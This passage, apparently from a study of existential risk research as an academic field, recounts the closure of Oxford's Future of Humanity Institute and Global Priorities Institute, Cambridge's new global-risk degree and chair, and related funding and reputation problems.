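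Serious scholars accepted invitations to join the Lifeboat Foundation's advisory boards. The University of Gothenburg's *Christian Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation* announced that one of its philosophy professors had joined as an expert on ethics, and named Peter Singer, Arthur Caplan and J.J.C. Smart as fellow members. The foundation's *Advisory Boards* page describes the boards as a "world-class think tank" whose members write reports and develop programmes as well as giving advice.

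In a 2012 exchange on LessWrong, one commenter complained that people kept listing the Lifeboat Foundation among existential risk charities although it did not appear to do anything useful. Another suggested that it was trying to raise the prestige of the cause, and respected some of its board members but did not know what to conclude from their presence. The first replied that joining a board seemed to require nothing of the member or the foundation, while each well-known member helped attract donations and more members. Commenters also found some of the projects linked to the foundation ridiculous, which made them unlikely to raise anyone's prestige.

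These remarks came from a comment thread, and nobody there had carefully studied the foundation's output. The point about cost still seems logically right to me, and it explains much of the difference from Cambridge.

A professor who sets up a centre at their own university will be embarrassed in front of colleagues if it fails, whereas someone who joins an advisory board of 1,600 people risks almost nothing. Lifeboat is also not among the four organisations that employed many of the leading authors in Jehn and colleagues' count.

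Physics Today (2026) described the work of XLab, the University of Chicago's existential risk laboratory, which teaches an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?" and organises conferences. One conference was linked to a 2025 declaration by Nobel laureates on preventing nuclear war. As well as lending their names, the laureates endorsed specific recommendations that readers could assess for themselves.

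### Reputation traps and the cost of warning

Reputation can also keep scholars away from a subject. Price calls this a "reputation trap". Outsiders avoid a disreputable subject because taking it seriously might damage their reputations. The people already studying it have lost theirs, so nobody listens when they offer evidence that the subject deserves attention.

Price's example was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful heat near room temperature. Two chemists made the claim in 1989, and most scientists rejected it after other laboratories failed to reproduce the results. Price argued that the rejection had since become circular: scientists ignored new experiments because they considered the subject pseudoscience, and they considered it pseudoscience because the old experiments had failed.

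Price accepts that such traps usually serve science well, since far more fringe ideas fail than succeed. They become dangerous when wrongly dismissing an idea could be disastrous, as with a warning about a new route to a pandemic. Price recommends that scientists learn to consider fringe ideas more readily when the stakes are high, and that they stop using insults such as "crank" and "crackpot", which attack a person's reputation rather than the argument.

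The disease experts who refused to let David Manheim quote them behaved much as Price would predict. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, examined a related fear in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a deadly virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never came. Those who would have to warn publicly rated their likelihood of warning at 4.56 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.25 for those who could stay anonymous. The public group also worried more about blame.

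Another study separated the fear of blame from the size of the danger. Some participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others imagined one with a 99% chance of killing a million, so expected deaths were about the same. Those facing the unlikely storm were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. Elected local officials also had a stronger preference for anonymity when a loss was unlikely but large. Among 500 AI researchers, worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for warning of an unlikely, severe AI risk and 2.96 for a likely, moderate one.

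People were much more willing to warn if somebody else had already done so. This helps explain why an early warning from someone like Rees can matter so much. A famous scientist with a secure post has less to lose by going first, and others can then follow at less risk. Warners also attracted less blame for a false alarm if they had said from the start that the danger was unlikely but worth addressing.

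These were mostly imagined situations, and the differences were modest. Even the people who had to warn about the virus publicly scored above the middle of the scale. Caviola and colleagues measured fear of blame for a false alarm, whereas in Price's trap a scholar can lose standing merely for studying the wrong subject. Their results make it more plausible that concern for reputation discourages warnings, but they do not show how many researchers it has kept out of existential risk studies.

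### When a supporter becomes a liability

Price's interest in cold fusion shows the danger of relying on a supporter's judgement. In 2015 reports about a reactor built by the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi impressed Price, who expected cold fusion to become mainstream soon. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) sided with the scientific consensus and objected that nobody had detected the gamma rays it should produce. Price also made bets on the subject, some with members of Silicon Valley's rationalist community, which had long taken AI risk seriously. In 2019 three physicists judged that neither Rossi nor a second company had shown evidence that made a real effect more likely than not.

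Price's defence is that cold fusion needed only a small chance of being real to deserve investigation. He suggested 5% as the bar. The judges were more sympathetic to that claim. Google had spent $10 million investigating cold fusion and found no excess heat, but Price was pleased that it had thought the search was worthwhile. His position is consistent, but it gives a hostile reader an easy way to mock the Cambridge centre, since one of the people vouching for its unusual subjects had also vouched for cold fusion.

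The Cambridge centre could point to other founders and advisers, but existential risk studies had a harder time distancing itself from Bostrom, who had supplied its name, its main definition and its best-known book on AI. When Bostrom apologised in January 2023 for a racist email he had written in 1996, critics could use it against the field as well as against him, although the email had no bearing on whether the arguments about extinction were sound.

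## Why two Oxford institutes closed

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024, fifteen months after he apologised for his 1996 email. But FHI's dispute with its host, Oxford's philosophy faculty, began before the scandal, and the institute had been unable to hire freely for about two years when the email became public. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which studied related questions in the same faculty and had a much more conventional academic record, closed in July 2025.

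### How the Future of Humanity Institute worked

James Martin was an IT entrepreneur and futurist who thought the twenty-first century would make or break humanity. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift in its history at the time. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom heard about the plan from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and put his case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift paid for Bostrom and three researchers for three years.

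FHI would have struggled to start without a donor like Martin. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, noted that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Sandberg worked there from 2006 until it closed, and he admits that his history is not unbiased.

At first, FHI had to work much like any other research group. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, in which FHI and a neighbouring ethics centre examined ways of improving people's mental abilities. Staff delivered the promised work and tried to keep some time for the questions that interested them more. They also needed to write papers that other academics would recognise as scholarship, partly because outside faculty members sat on FHI's appointment panels. Between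 November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. That was a lot for such a small group, though Sandberg concedes that staff may have done a fair part of it mainly to satisfy grants.

Global catastrophic risk was the subject of a book and a conference in 2008. The conference brought together people who had studied different dangers, including some from outside universities, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI risk. At a workshop the same year, participants gave their own risk estimates in a survey. Sandberg calls the conference a milestone in building an academic community, which seems fair, since the field had no department or journal to bring its members together.

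Bostrom wanted to spare his researchers the usual academic chores. Nobody had to teach, and the pressure to publish in journals eased over the years. FHI held very few planning meetings. Staff worked out their ideas on large shared whiteboards, where a passing colleague could spot a mistake or join in.

In return, they accepted insecure jobs. FHI hired people for two or three years at a time because, in Sandberg's view, firing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible. It offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. The short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates, and Sandberg thought they also kept out careerists. They must have kept out some good researchers too, especially those who would have had to leave a permanent post. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg conceded that short contracts were bad for people's careers and hurt FHI once it could no longer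 hire. For illustration, a group of 40 that extends 30% of its contracts and replaces nobody would shrink to 12 after one round.

### Starting topics and handing them on

FHI looked for neglected topics, tried to show that progress on them was possible, attracted other researchers and then left the topics to others. AI governance, the study of how societies should manage the development and use of AI, went through all these stages. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a programme on it and published a research agenda in 2018. The programme became FHI's largest team, then left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says the team left to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration, so this was not simply a planned handover.

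FHI wound down most of its work on human enhancement from about 2010 because it had decided that catastrophic risks and AI mattered more. The reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers that all relied on the same catastrophe models might all go wrong together. Sandberg found the work useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which eventually passed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

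FHI also helped start organisations that it never controlled. The group blog *Overcoming Bias*, launched in 2006, led to the forum LessWrong. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped set up the Cambridge centre and became its founding executive director.

FHI had plenty of job applicants, but its staff often found them too narrow and too uninterested in connecting their research with other people's. The Research Scholars Programme, which Owen Cotton-Barratt led from 2018, was meant to fix this by giving promising young researchers two years at FHI to learn the subject and contribute to it. Few other places gave potential recruits the sustained contact with the field that Frickel and Gross thought a movement needs. FHI also began to fund Oxford doctoral students whose work was close to its own, in subjects from law to zoology.

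Two of the research scholars worked with Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at FHI, on a test of whether AI models give truthful answers. Major developers later used the test. Another scholar, Carla Zoe Cremer, became a prominent critic of the field and co-wrote *Democratising Risk*.

### Outgrowing the faculty

FHI's income rose sharply after the success of *Superintelligence*. Sandberg's report lists these sums:

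| Period | Source | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006–2012 | James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
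| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

The first four rows total about £4.2 million over a decade. The 2018 grant was more than three times that amount, and the donation behind it was then the biggest in the philosophy faculty's history. FHI never spent much of it. The faculty had few administrators to process new appointments, and later it stopped FHI from making them.

At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. Most of its researchers were not philosophers, so it fit awkwardly in a philosophy faculty. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to hire a senior person whose discipline belonged to another faculty, or anyone without a conventional academic background.

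FHI and the faculty also judged research differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Open Philanthropy's large, unrestricted donation probably widened the gap, because FHI no longer had to write papers that a philosophy faculty would value, as it had when it depended on academic grants.

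Even people in the field disagree about the quality of FHI's research. Cremer told Ough that much of it was poor and perhaps even harmful to people's understanding of global risk. Seth Baum, who runs a rival institute, credited Bostrom and his colleagues with backing up their fame with significant research. In 2021 the British prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, by FHI's Toby Ord, to the United Nations General Assembly. But an academic from another Oxford department had the impression that the philosophers had a low opinion of FHI.

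Both sides had reason to complain about administration. FHI's staff jokingly defined a unit of work, the "Oxford", as reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to expand the forecasting project he led to cover the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the expansion never happened because the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit needed to hire outside software engineers.

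The university's complaints were smaller but numerous. Staff used Gmail instead of the official email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an earlier magazine version of Ough's history, describes a SIM card that FHI bought for a visitor and forgot to cancel, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bills. These lapses would matter little in a small company, but a faculty answers to the university for its staff's spending and safety.

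Nearly all the detail about these quarrels comes from people who worked at FHI. The faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough. The magazine that ran the earlier version discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's most important funder. The faculty may have had better reasons than these anecdotes suggest.

### From the freeze to the closure

In 2019, FHI's staff held a brainstorming session on existential risks to FHI itself, and many of them named some form of administrative obstruction, including a hiring freeze. In 2020, the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds.

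The freeze seems to have been aimed at FHI in particular. The pandemic led many universities to cut back on hiring that year, but it cannot fully explain the freeze, because FHI was also banned from raising money and the restrictions continued for years, with occasional negotiated exceptions. Meanwhile, GPI continued to receive large donations. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £2,065,000 for GPI's running costs in February 2023, and later recommended two more grants worth £2,395,000 in total, partly through Oxford University.

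The effect was severe because FHI relied on short contracts. By June 2022 the number of staff had fallen back to its 2017 level. Tanya Singh, who ran much of FHI's administration and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that month, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. According to staff, the university reacted badly.

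Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 and wrote a letter to Bostrom that was shared with staff and some of FHI's allies. It praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put little effort into communicating with staff. It also said that he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and that FHI had suffered for it. Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought it well-meant but told Ough it "set us back administratively by about a year". The letter gave the faculty a senior colleague's opinion that FHI was badly managed, but it cannot have caused the freeze, which had begun the year before.

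The email scandal followed in January 2023, soon after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had embarrassed the effective altruism movement. In 1996 Bostrom, a 23-year-old student, had written to a transhumanist mailing list during a discussion of offensive ways of speaking. He claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how he thought others would interpret the claim. Torres found the message many years later. Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the archive and published the message himself.

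In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom repudiated the message completely and said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He called it unfair that unequal access to education, food and healthcare sometimes produces differences in skills. But he left it to others to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, and his critics focused on this. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology. The university told the student newspaper Cherwell that it condemned the email's views in the strongest terms and was investigating.

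Oxford suspended Bostrom during the inquiry and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any work for FHI. Staff who asked about FHI's future could not get an answer, because the university considered this a matter for the director. On 10 August 2023 the investigators told Bostrom that they did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. He returned to work, but FHI had gone seven months without its director during a crisis.

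Over these years, senior staff considered several ways to save FHI. Under one plan, Bostrom would have directed the research while a chief executive ran the organisation. Other options were to join an Oxford college, move to the physics faculty or leave the university. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, which had helped make a strange subject respectable. They suspected the philosophy faculty of blocking the move to physics, but Ough offers no proof.

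In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk and told him he would have to return his computer.

### What remains unexplained

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The Oxford Times quoted Bostrom describing a growing pressure to conform and a "death by bureaucracy". The university told the same newspaper that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a university spokesperson called this a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. The university gave no reason for the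 closure in either statement.

Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately said it was closing FHI because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage it, and had said no when he asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted this account. The dates partly support it, because the freeze came more than two years before the scandal, but the scandal may have made it harder for anyone at Oxford to argue for saving FHI.

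Several people who worked at FHI put part of the blame on FHI itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had earlier managed its relations with the university, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cremer thought Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher but not the head of an institute in such a political position. Even Sandberg, who otherwise defended FHI, admitted in his final report that the institute put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

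*FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a LessWrong discussion, offers a less reliable explanation. One commenter had heard gossip that much of the friction came from hiring so many junior people for the governance team and the Research Scholars Programme. Another replied that this was misleading or only a small part of the story. If the gossip is right, some of FHI's best field-building work also caused much of the friction with its hosts.

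These explanations are compatible. A slow faculty and an uncooperative institute could easily have made each other worse, which is the most plausible account on the available evidence. It doesn't explain why the faculty chose a freeze, which made recovery almost impossible. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, a 2024 post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, noted that the faculty had not made its reasons public. Ough later sent the university detailed questions, and it replied with the statement it had already released.

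Hostility to the subject probably does not fully explain the closures. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. The new lab had different staff and emphasized classical philosophy much more.

### The Global Priorities Institute

Ough described GPI as less zany and more "academically legible" than FHI, and noted that it had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. GPI closed in 2025, the year his book appeared.

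GPI opened in 2018 under the philosopher Hilary Greaves to study how to do the most good and to interest other academics in the question. Greaves's paper on defining existential catastrophe came from GPI, and one of its researchers, Lucius Caviola, led the *Crying wolf* experiments. The institute worked in philosophy, economics and psychology, and mostly framed its questions as problems those disciplines already recognised.

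One such problem is whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should outweigh a modest benefit that is certain. Much of the case for longtermism depends on the answer, but philosophers can also study the question as a puzzle in decision theory without caring about extinction. Economists have long argued about the social discount rate, which sets how much less a society values later benefits. At a rate of 2% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 14% of the same benefit today, and one 500 years away for about 0.005%. The case for paying now to protect distant generations therefore depends heavily on the rate. Frickel and Gross call this kind of work framing, and GPI was unusually good at it.

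The Global Priorities Institute lists its publications on its closing page. Its staff philosophers published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which are among the most prestigious philosophy journals. The economics list includes papers in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, but affiliates wrote these. Staff economists published in good specialist journals, such as the *Journal of Development Economics*.

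GPI also supported work critical of the field. David Thorstad, one of its philosophers, published a paper in *Ethics* on mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk, and another questioning whether reducing such risk has astronomical value. Sandberg thought FHI's main intellectual failing may have been a shared picture of the future that needed to be challenged more often. GPI's researchers published some of those challenges in journals that other philosophers read.

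Over seven years GPI held 20 academic workshops and ran a summer fellowship for early-career researchers. Its predoctoral programme gave young economists research experience before a doctorate and placed 14 of them at universities including Chicago, Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. Few other organisations in the field could show that mainstream departments wanted the people they had trained.

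GPI nevertheless closed at the end of July 2025. Its closing page gives no reason, and neither Oxford nor GPI's funders seem to have published one. There is no public evidence that the faculty wanted GPI to close or that its money ran out, though the end of a major grant is an obvious possibility because Open Philanthropy had paid millions of pounds towards its running costs.

Universities also close interdisciplinary centres unrelated to existential risk. Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026) reported that University College London would disband an arts and humanities centre because it was no longer financially sustainable. Even when its research is good, a centre that sits between departments is probably easier to cut than a department with students to teach.

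GPI's conventional scholarship probably helped it for a while. It could accept large donations while FHI was under a freeze, although better manners towards the faculty might explain this equally well. But a strong publication record does not oblige a university to keep an institute open, or a donor to keep funding it. GPI even relied on another university's goodwill for its director. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt thanked the University of Toronto for granting leave to take over from Greaves, and planned to return there to teach.

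GPI's scholarship helped its researchers more than it helped the institute. A paper in *Ethics* helps a philosopher apply to any department in the world, and the young economists already had places elsewhere. FHI's former staff also found work in AI companies, think tanks and government, where fewer employers cared about journal papers.

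## How Cambridge added a degree and permanent posts

Neither of the Oxford institutes ran a degree, so closing them would not have ended any student's course. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was in much the same position for almost 13 years after its launch in November 2012. It now has a master's degree and an endowed chair, and it expects its first doctoral students in October 2027.

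A degree gives a university a reason to keep a subject going, because students pay fees and a new group applies every year. It also forces researchers to decide what newcomers have to learn and what makes a good essay, because they have to teach students and mark their work. Members of a research centre can put off those decisions for decades while each works on a different question.

An endowed chair is a professorship that a university pays for with the income from a permanent fund. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) announced a $1 million grant to the centre and said that the institute's support had paid for a director's post for five years. If the whole grant had gone to that post, it would have supplied $200,000 a year for those five years. A fund that paid out 4% a year would need $5 million to supply the same amount, but it could keep paying one professor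 after another. Chairs also help with recruitment. When Cambridge proposed an endowed chair in Irish history, it argued that Oxford's existing one had helped Oxford attract the best doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

### Living on grants

For most of its history, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk planned its work around the end dates of grants. In early 2020 it reported that a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that supports research at Cambridge, would help to keep its programmes going until 2024, with matching money from philanthropists and foundations. It was recruiting up to four researchers on a grant that ended in August 2024. A second Templeton project, A Science of Global Risk, paid for three more people, including a geoscientist who had developed video games to teach people in the Caribbean about volcanoes.

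The centre spent some of this money on bringing people together. Staff and guests presented unfinished work at a weekly seminar, and visiting researchers stayed for a few days to several months. The centre postponed its April 2020 conference on catastrophic risk when the COVID-19 pandemic began. It held the conference again in 2022, along with a fortnight of meetings. Its researchers produced 24 publications that year, some in leading journals such as *Nature*.

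Even the director's job depended on a donor. The Future of Life Institute said in its announcement that the centre could not have recruited Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, without the institute's support. Connelly began the five-year post in July 2023. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, S. M. Amadae succeeded him in March 2025. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, still directs the centre.

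The centre now belongs to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, in Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities. An institute like this should suit a mixed group of researchers better than a single-discipline faculty does. But the philosophers remained important to the centre, because they submitted its work to a national assessment and later backed its degree.

### How the university counted influence

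Britain's funding bodies periodically grade universities' research and use the grades to distribute money. In the 2021 round, a quarter of the grade depended on what the research had changed outside academia. Universities had to submit case studies as evidence, and Cambridge submitted one on the centre under philosophy. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* lists two international conferences, more than 35 expert workshops, more than 60 visitors, and advice to new organisations outside universities.

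The best-supported claim concerns the British Parliament. In 2018 Natalie Jones, then a Cambridge doctoral student, co-wrote a paper recommending an all-party group (an informal group of MPs and peers) on future generations. The centre's researchers set one up with politicians from several parties and ran its secretariat for the first year. The group's coordinator testified that it would not exist without their research. Lord Bird, who became its co-chair, similarly credited the centre for his campaign for a Future Generations Bill. Both statements come from interested parties, but they are specific, and the paper came before the group.

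Other claims are weaker. The university said that the centre had significantly influenced a European Commission white paper on AI, but the evidence it listed was a copy of the centre's own advice, which does not show whether the Commission took it. The case study also reports that after a Vatican workshop in 2014, the economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired the centre, urged the Pope to speak about climate change. Dasgupta was eminent long before the centre existed, so it is hard to say how much credit the centre deserves for this.

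Claims about AI companies fall somewhere in between. Researchers at the centre and FHI led a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which suggested that developers might sometimes need to assess risks before publishing. In early 2019, OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results, and the university presented this as a response to the report. The timing fits, but the company may have had other reasons.

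The exercise rewards effects outside academia, so a case study like this is poor evidence that other academics had accepted the subject. But the case study did give a philosophy faculty a formal reason to value a kind of work that philosophy journals seldom publish. One of the testimonials came from the president of the Future of Life Institute, which was paying for the centre's director two years later. The centre therefore drew both evidence of its success and some of its income from allies outside the university.

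### The master's degree

On the recommendation of the philosophy faculty's degree committee, the University of Cambridge approved a master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, from October 2025. The course takes a year full-time. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) reported that the first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds including mathematics, medicine and politics. They graduated in July 2026 and were moving into finance, the civil service, think tanks and other work.

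The University of Cambridge divides the course as follows:

| Part of the course | Teaching | Share of final mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core and elective modules | 24 hours of core seminars, and at least four electives of 6 hours each | 40%, for two essays of up to 5,000 words |
| Futures methodologies | 8 hours | 5%, for a 2,500-word essay |
| Dissertation of up to 12,000 words | 6 hours of individual supervision | 50% |
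| Work in progress | Seminars led by students | 5%, for a presentation |

The core modules cover what drives global risks, what makes them worse and how people might reduce them. Across the course, students can study AI, nuclear weapons and geopolitics, pandemics, and disasters. The electives change each year with the staff's research interests, so only about half of the seminar teaching is fixed. This is sensible for a small group of teachers, but it means that the degree has produced less agreement about the subject than one might expect. The centre did already have a textbook, *The Era of Global Risk*, an introduction to existential risk studies edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023).

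Futures methods are ways of thinking systematically about events that have no close precedent. In a scenario exercise, participants play governments or companies and make decisions as an imagined crisis unfolds. In horizon scanning, a group of experts proposes emerging issues and then narrows the list to those that most deserve attention. Eight hours seems short to learn these methods, since many of the field's probability estimates are poor and the better methods are demanding. Students can go further in their dissertations if they find a supervisor who knows the method.

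The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also wants the course to warn students about irresponsible research. Its *About the Mphil* gives the course two purposes, training researchers and producing well-informed people in policy and industry. The first graduates' jobs fit the second purpose better. Sending graduates into policy and industry may do more to reduce risk than adding another 30 researchers to compete for a few grants, but it will not by itself enlarge the field's small pool of authors and referees.

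Students who want to stay in research have had to apply to another Cambridge faculty for a doctorate, on a topic its staff were willing to supervise. In September 2026 the university opened applications for the centre's own PhD, which removes that obstacle. The PhD takes three to four years full-time, and students write a thesis of up to 80,000 words and attend the weekly seminar. Applicants from the MPhil will normally need a distinction.

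The new PhD has a drawback for students who want to become academics. Someone with a doctorate in economics can apply to economics departments all over the world, but hardly any university has a department of global risk. Graduates will have to persuade political scientists, engineers or public health researchers to hire them over people with doctorates in those subjects. The old arrangement was less convenient but gave students a conventional qualification.

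### One permanent chair and several short contracts

Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur and friend of Martin Rees, gave the centre several million dollars to endow the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees called the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". The university does not seem to have announced who will hold the chair. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Professor S. M. Amadae*, as saved in June 2026, listed the directorship but no named professorship.

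The people who run the degree have much less job security. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2* advertised two posts to design and lead the MPhil, funded for four years. The university has since advertised two more teaching jobs, funded for three years.

| Post or programme | What supports it | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rees Feinberg Professorship | An endowment | Indefinite |
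| MPhil and PhD | University approval and student demand | No set end, but the university could withdraw them |
| Two assistant professors, advertised in 2024 | Fixed-term funds | Four years at first |
| A further assistant professor, due to start by September 2026 | Fixed-term funds | Three years at first |
| A teaching associate, from November 2026 | Fixed-term funds | Three years at first |

If the university filled these jobs on schedule, the initial funding for all four will run out in about 2029, before the first PhD students finish in autumn 2030 at the earliest. The university may well extend the posts, and fees from a full course would be a good reason to do so. But the endowment pays for one professor, who cannot both teach the whole MPhil and supervise the doctoral students. The centre's other researchers will still need grants.

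Existential risk research at Cambridge is therefore better protected than FHI was, though not fully. The university would find it awkward to abolish a chair that a donor endowed for this subject, or to stop a course halfway through. It could still let the short contracts lapse and leave the new professor with very few colleagues.

### Chicago and Stanford

XLab, at the University of Chicago, is trying to follow a similar path but is at an earlier stage. The physicist Daniel Holz founded it a few years after the Cambridge centre opened. The Future of Life Institute announced $380,000 in *The University of Chicago* (2023) to help XLab build interest among students and academics, with the eventual aim of offering a minor, a secondary subject within an undergraduate degree. As of June 2026, XLab hoped to offer a degree programme but did not yet have one. Holz told Physics Today that the ultimate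 goal was "to create a new discipline".

XLab also depends on a narrow range of funders with strong views about which risks matter. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* (2025) describes two grants, totalling $380,800, that Open Philanthropy recommended for XLab's summer programme. The money came from a fund for building capacity to address risks from advanced AI. XLab's students have also studied nuclear winter and the testing of wastewater for signs of a pandemic, but a laboratory that relies on such grants has a reason to favour AI.

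Stanford's initiative is active, but it looks more like a programme of events and teaching than the beginnings of a department. *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the initiative began in May 2020 and offered a class on "preventing human extinction". By June 2022 the initiative had received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and smaller sums from two other funders. It has held a conference every year since 2023. According to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026*, all in-person places for the April 2026 meeting were taken.

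The speakers at that meeting included Stuart Russell on AI and Rose Gottemoeller, an arms control specialist, on weapons of mass destruction. Most already had posts in established departments, think tanks or security centres. Stanford can therefore hold a serious conference cheaply and with real experts, without creating many jobs in existential risk studies. The weakness is that attendees go back to employers who may not care whether they work on the subject again.

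### The change of name

Cambridge left "existential risk" out of the titles of both the degree and the chair. In 2024 it was still advertising the MPhil to prospective staff as the "world's first full-time postgraduate course in Existential Risk Studies". It promised students starting in October 2026 an understanding of the "emerging transdisciplinary field of Existential Risk Studies". For those starting a year later, it replaced that phrase with "the field of global risk studies", which it said includes existential risk.

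The university has not explained the change on its course pages, but it has some fairly obvious advantages. A graduate applying to a bank or a ministry will find "global risk and resilience" easier to explain. Smaller disasters also leave more evidence, so students can test their ideas against records of real ones. The wider subject may appeal to donors too. Feinberg worried, among other things, about a flood or solar flare that took out a whole region's electricity grid, which could be terrible without being an existential risk.

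Amadae argues for breadth on the grounds that many threats do harm in the same ways. A volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter could all cause food shortages, so a country that prepares for one is partly prepared for the others. This is a good argument for studying food supplies, but it works less well for an AI system that escapes human control or a regime that could never be overthrown, because stored food and spare power lines would do little to prevent either.

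The degree could become a course in disaster management, which other universities already teach. Jehn and colleagues found that the field's own climate literature neglects existential risk, which gives some reason to worry. For now the broader name seems worth it, because existential risk remains in the syllabus and in the centre's own name. One could easily check for drift by reading each year's dissertations and counting how many consider whether humanity could recover.

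## Career networks and research training

A career network is an organised group of people who want to work on a cause or fund it, and who share advice, contacts and job information. Existential risk studies had one when the field still offered very few careers. The Lifeboat Foundation (2010) announced the Existential Risk Reduction Career Network on its blog in June 2010, and the network was advertising for members on LessWrong in 2012. Newcomers had to request an invitation.

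The network was for people who would take fairly well-paid jobs and donate a substantial part of their income to organisations such as FHI, the Lifeboat Foundation and the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Members compared careers, advised one another on job applications, helped each other find interviews and occasionally hired from within the group. Students could join to discuss university admissions and internships. The Lifeboat Foundation gave the example of a member in a large corporation who could tell a future donor how to apply for a job. Most of the jobs members discussed probably had nothing to do with existential risk.

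### Why the network wanted donors

In 2012 there was hardly anywhere to work on existential risk. James Martin's school was giving FHI less than £200,000 a year on average. The Singularity Institute's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), a fundraising appeal, listed 11 new research publications among the year's achievements. In 2010 the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, had invited students who wanted to donate but had no money to volunteer instead by proofreading publications, making online videos or organising monthly dinner parties to win new supporters.

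A hypothetical example shows why donating looked better than applying for a job. Suppose the field has ten research posts, each costing $80,000 a year. An able person who wins one takes it from the next-best applicant, so the field gains only the difference between their contributions. Two such people who instead become programmers and each donate $40,000 a year can fund an eleventh post.

The reasoning depends on money being scarcer than good researchers. The network's organisers hoped that its members would eventually supply a large fraction of the beneficiaries' funding, but there seems to be no public record of what they gave. Whatever they gave, once a few very rich donors began funding the field, an able person could often contribute more by doing the work than by donating. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to FHI was worth £13.3 million, as much as 1,330 people would give in a year at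 £10,000 each.

### From donating to direct work

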